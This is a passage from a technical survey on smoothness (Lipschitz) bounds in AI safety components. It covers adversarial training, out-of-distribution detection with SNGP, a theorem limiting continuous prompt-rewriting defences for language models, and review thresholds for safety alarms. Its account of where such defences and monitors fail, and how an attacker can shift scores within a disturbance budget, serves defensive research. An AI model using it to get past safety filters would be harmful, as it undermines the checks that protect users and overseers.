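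In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to turn photographs into similar ones of another class. Robustly trained models tended to give the new images the old label. This evidence is weaker because the new labels came from the generator, and the study checked their quality by whether ordinary classifiers agreed with them, which favours ordinary classifiers in the comparison.

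Several results suggest that designers can reduce the problem without giving up robustness:

- Tramèr and colleagues added rotated and shifted digits to robust training. The models then agreed with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network.
- *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when training includes both at once. It relied on human labels, because the earlier automated method got some labels wrong.
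- *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph. They resisted changes even after the correct label had changed, but using the known labels of other nodes reduced this without lowering accuracy or robustness to attacks.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a text safety classifier whose training data include 155,769 harmless "twins" of harmful prompts. These teach the classifier to give different answers to similar prompts when only one is harmful.

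### Smooth networks that cannot recognise unfamiliar inputs

A safety component should also detect inputs unlike its training data, and an upper bound on the slope cannot ensure this. The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ is 1-Lipschitz, but it maps $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 100)$ to the same point. If $x_2$ was always near zero in training, a detector that uses only the output will classify $(0, 100)$ as familiar.

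Researchers call this feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that test accuracy cannot reveal it, and that a smaller Lipschitz constant can make it worse. Even the orthogonal-matrix networks described earlier can collapse inputs, because the MaxMin activation maps both $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$.

The remedy is to add a lower bound. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, require an encoder $h$ to satisfy

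$$L_1\|x - x'\| \ \le\ \|h(x) - h(x')\| \ \le\ L_2\|x - x'\|$$

with $L_1$ above zero. Their method, SNGP, uses residual blocks that compute $x + g(x)$. If $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\alpha$, the correction can cancel at most a share $\alpha$ of the difference between two inputs, or add at most that share. Each block therefore multiplies distances by a factor between $1 - \alpha$ and $1 + \alpha$. With ten blocks and $\alpha = 0.1$, the encoder keeps at least 35% of every distance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the guarantee falls to 0.1%. At $\alpha = 1$ it disappears, since $g(x) = -x$ would send every input to zero.

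SNGP then replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, which is less certain about embeddings farther from those of the training data. It measures the similarity of two embeddings a distance $r$ apart as $e^{-r^2/2}$, which is 0.61 at $r = 1$ and 0.01 at $r = 3$.

Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the networks detected images from two other datasets. In the table, 1 is a perfect detection score.

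| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 ms |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 ms |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 ms |

Here the Gaussian process alone gave most of the gain. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, neither change alone improved the detection of house numbers, but together they raised the score from 0.882 to 0.923.

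The proof only partly explains these results. It assumes that $\alpha$ is below 1, but Liu and colleagues treat the limit on the weight norms as an adjustable setting, and the SNGP runs in *probly* (2026) use a limit of 6. Most image networks also compress their input, and no continuous function can map 3,072 numbers to fewer without sending some different inputs to the same point. For these networks, the lower bound can hold at best for a limited set of realistic inputs, which may exclude those that a detector most needs to recognise.

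*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether uncertainty estimates from deterministic methods such as SNGP separate right predictions from wrong ones on distorted images. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, SNGP scored 0.833, an ensemble 0.850, and the spread of an ordinary classifier's probabilities 0.782. The method from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which also uses spectral normalisation, scored 0.673 on CIFAR-10 and 0.467 on simulated driving scenes. On the driving scenes, SNGP scored 0.853 and the ordinary classifier 0.854, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat the ordinary classifier.

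They also found that stronger two-sided constraints did not reliably improve the uncertainty scores. They suspect this is because Euclidean distance between images is a poor measure of their similarity. If so, two-sided bounds have the same weakness as certificates, since both depend on a meaningful distance.

More recent assessments are mixed. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still counts SNGP among the strongest single-network methods, but notes that it misses the disagreement between separately trained networks. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports that spectral normalisation with a residual connection raised one detection score from 0.544 to 0.628 for very different images, and helped less with similar ones. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes networks in which the designer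 sets both bounds directly, without relying on $\alpha$.

### A limit on continuous rewriters

Some defences for language models rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proved that smoothness limits what such a rewriter can do. Let $f(x)$ be a continuous score for how dangerous the model's response to prompt $x$ is, and call a prompt safe if $f(x) < \tau$. Suppose the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. If a continuous rewriter leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave some prompt $z$ with $f(z) = \tau$ unchanged, so it cannot make every prompt safe.

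Because the space is connected, some prompt $z$ on the edge of the safe region is not safe but has safe prompts as close to it as we like. Their scores are below $\tau$ and approach $f(z)$, so $f(z)$ must be exactly $\tau$. The rewriter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must leave $z$ unchanged too.

A continuous rewriter may leave very few prompts at the threshold. For example, let prompts be numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. A rewriter that keeps every $x$ up to 0.5 and replaces larger ones with $1 - x$ is continuous and makes every unsafe prompt safe. Only $x = 0.5$ stays exactly at the threshold. If real harm begins at 0.5, the designer can set $\tau$ to 0.49 and accept that the rewriter will change a few harmless prompts.

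Proving that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold requires a further condition. Suppose the rewriter has Lipschitz constant $K$, and $\ell$ is the largest change in score per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewrite. The rewriter can move a prompt at distance $r$ from $z$ by at most $(K+1)r$, and so lower its score by at most $\ell(K+1)r$. If the score rises faster than $\ell(K+1)$ per unit of distance in some direction from $z$, the rewriter cannot bring it back down to the threshold. This condition cannot hold if the rewriter moves prompts in the direction in which the score is steepest.

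Bhatt and colleagues illustrated the condition on a grid of 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of them unsafe. One rewriter moved points almost at right angles to the direction in which the danger fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three points would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. A second rewriter, which could jump up to eight grid steps and so was not continuous, left none unsafe. Both rewriters moved points on the grid rather than editing real prompts.

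The theorem does not apply to classifiers that refuse a prompt, discrete rules such as blocklists, or human review. It also does not limit output filters or safety training of the model itself. Real prompts are also separate strings of characters, so they do not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues answer that one can always draw a continuous function through a finite set of measured scores, but the points in between may not correspond to any prompt.

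A version of the result also holds for finite sets. If a rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every other prompt safe, it must send at least two different prompts to the same output. Replacing every harmful prompt with the same harmless one does this too, so it is hardly a defect. But a team that wants to investigate attacks later must log the original prompts, because it may not be able to recover them from the rewritten ones.

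### Choosing by use

Before setting a bound, a designer should collect pairs of inputs that are close together but need opposite answers. If the closest pair is $d$ apart and disturbances can reach $d/2$, the same disturbed input could have come from either original input. No classifier can then always be right, however steep it is, so the component needs another sensor or more context. If disturbances are much smaller than $d/2$, the steepness to allow is $2m/d$.

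A critic that ranks actions should be smooth but not flat. The minimal-change filter of Nakamura and colleagues needed a score that kept falling as actions became riskier. The designer should check that the critic ranks actions known to be safer above those known to be riskier. If safety ends abruptly, as at the edge of a table, a steeper score is better than one that blurs the boundary.

Smoothness is worth having in an alarm if the main risk is noise or slight tampering. If one word, digit or object can change whether the alarm should sound, explicit rules should catch the known cases, and training on pairs of similar inputs with different correct answers can help with the rest. An alarm that must also catch unfamiliar inputs needs a separate check for them.

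A Lipschitz bound also shows which cases an alarm should pass to a person. Suppose the score measures danger, the threshold is 0.5, $L = 2$, and disturbances move the input by at most 0.1. The score can then change by at most $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, which gives this rule:

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Allow |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Send to a person |
| Above 0.7 | Block |

If the observed score is 0.72, the undisturbed input scored at least 0.52, so blocking it matches the decision the system would have made without the disturbance. An attacker who can disturb the input by the same amount can lower a score of 0.8 to 0.6, which sends the case to a person, but cannot get any input that scores 0.5 or more allowed automatically. Like any certificate, the rule needs a proven upper bound on $L$.

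Rescaling the scores will not reduce the number of cases sent to reviewers, because the same inputs still fall inside the middle band. If reviewers receive too many cases, the designer has to reduce the disturbance or train for larger margins relative to $L$. The rule also misses a dangerous input that the classifier confidently scores at 0.1, so reviewers should see a random sample of the allowed cases too.

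A smooth reward suits a training target when similar outputs deserve similar rewards, as with the style of a summary. Smoothness then helps prevent small groups of similar outputs from wrongly getting much higher rewards than the outputs around them. When one digit decides whether an answer is correct, a program that checks the answer is better than a smoothed reward. In both cases, people should regularly judge some of the highest-scoring outputs to catch errors that affect a wide range of outputs.

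A function that supports a proof is the easiest kind to make smooth. Unlike a classifier, which has to reproduce given labels, a barrier function can take any values that satisfy the proof's conditions, so the designer can look for a smooth one. The proof needs a proven bound on the function's slope if it extends checks at a finite set of states to the states between them. If an exact verifier can handle the network, or the system has a special property like the freeway's, the proof may not need a Lipschitz bound.
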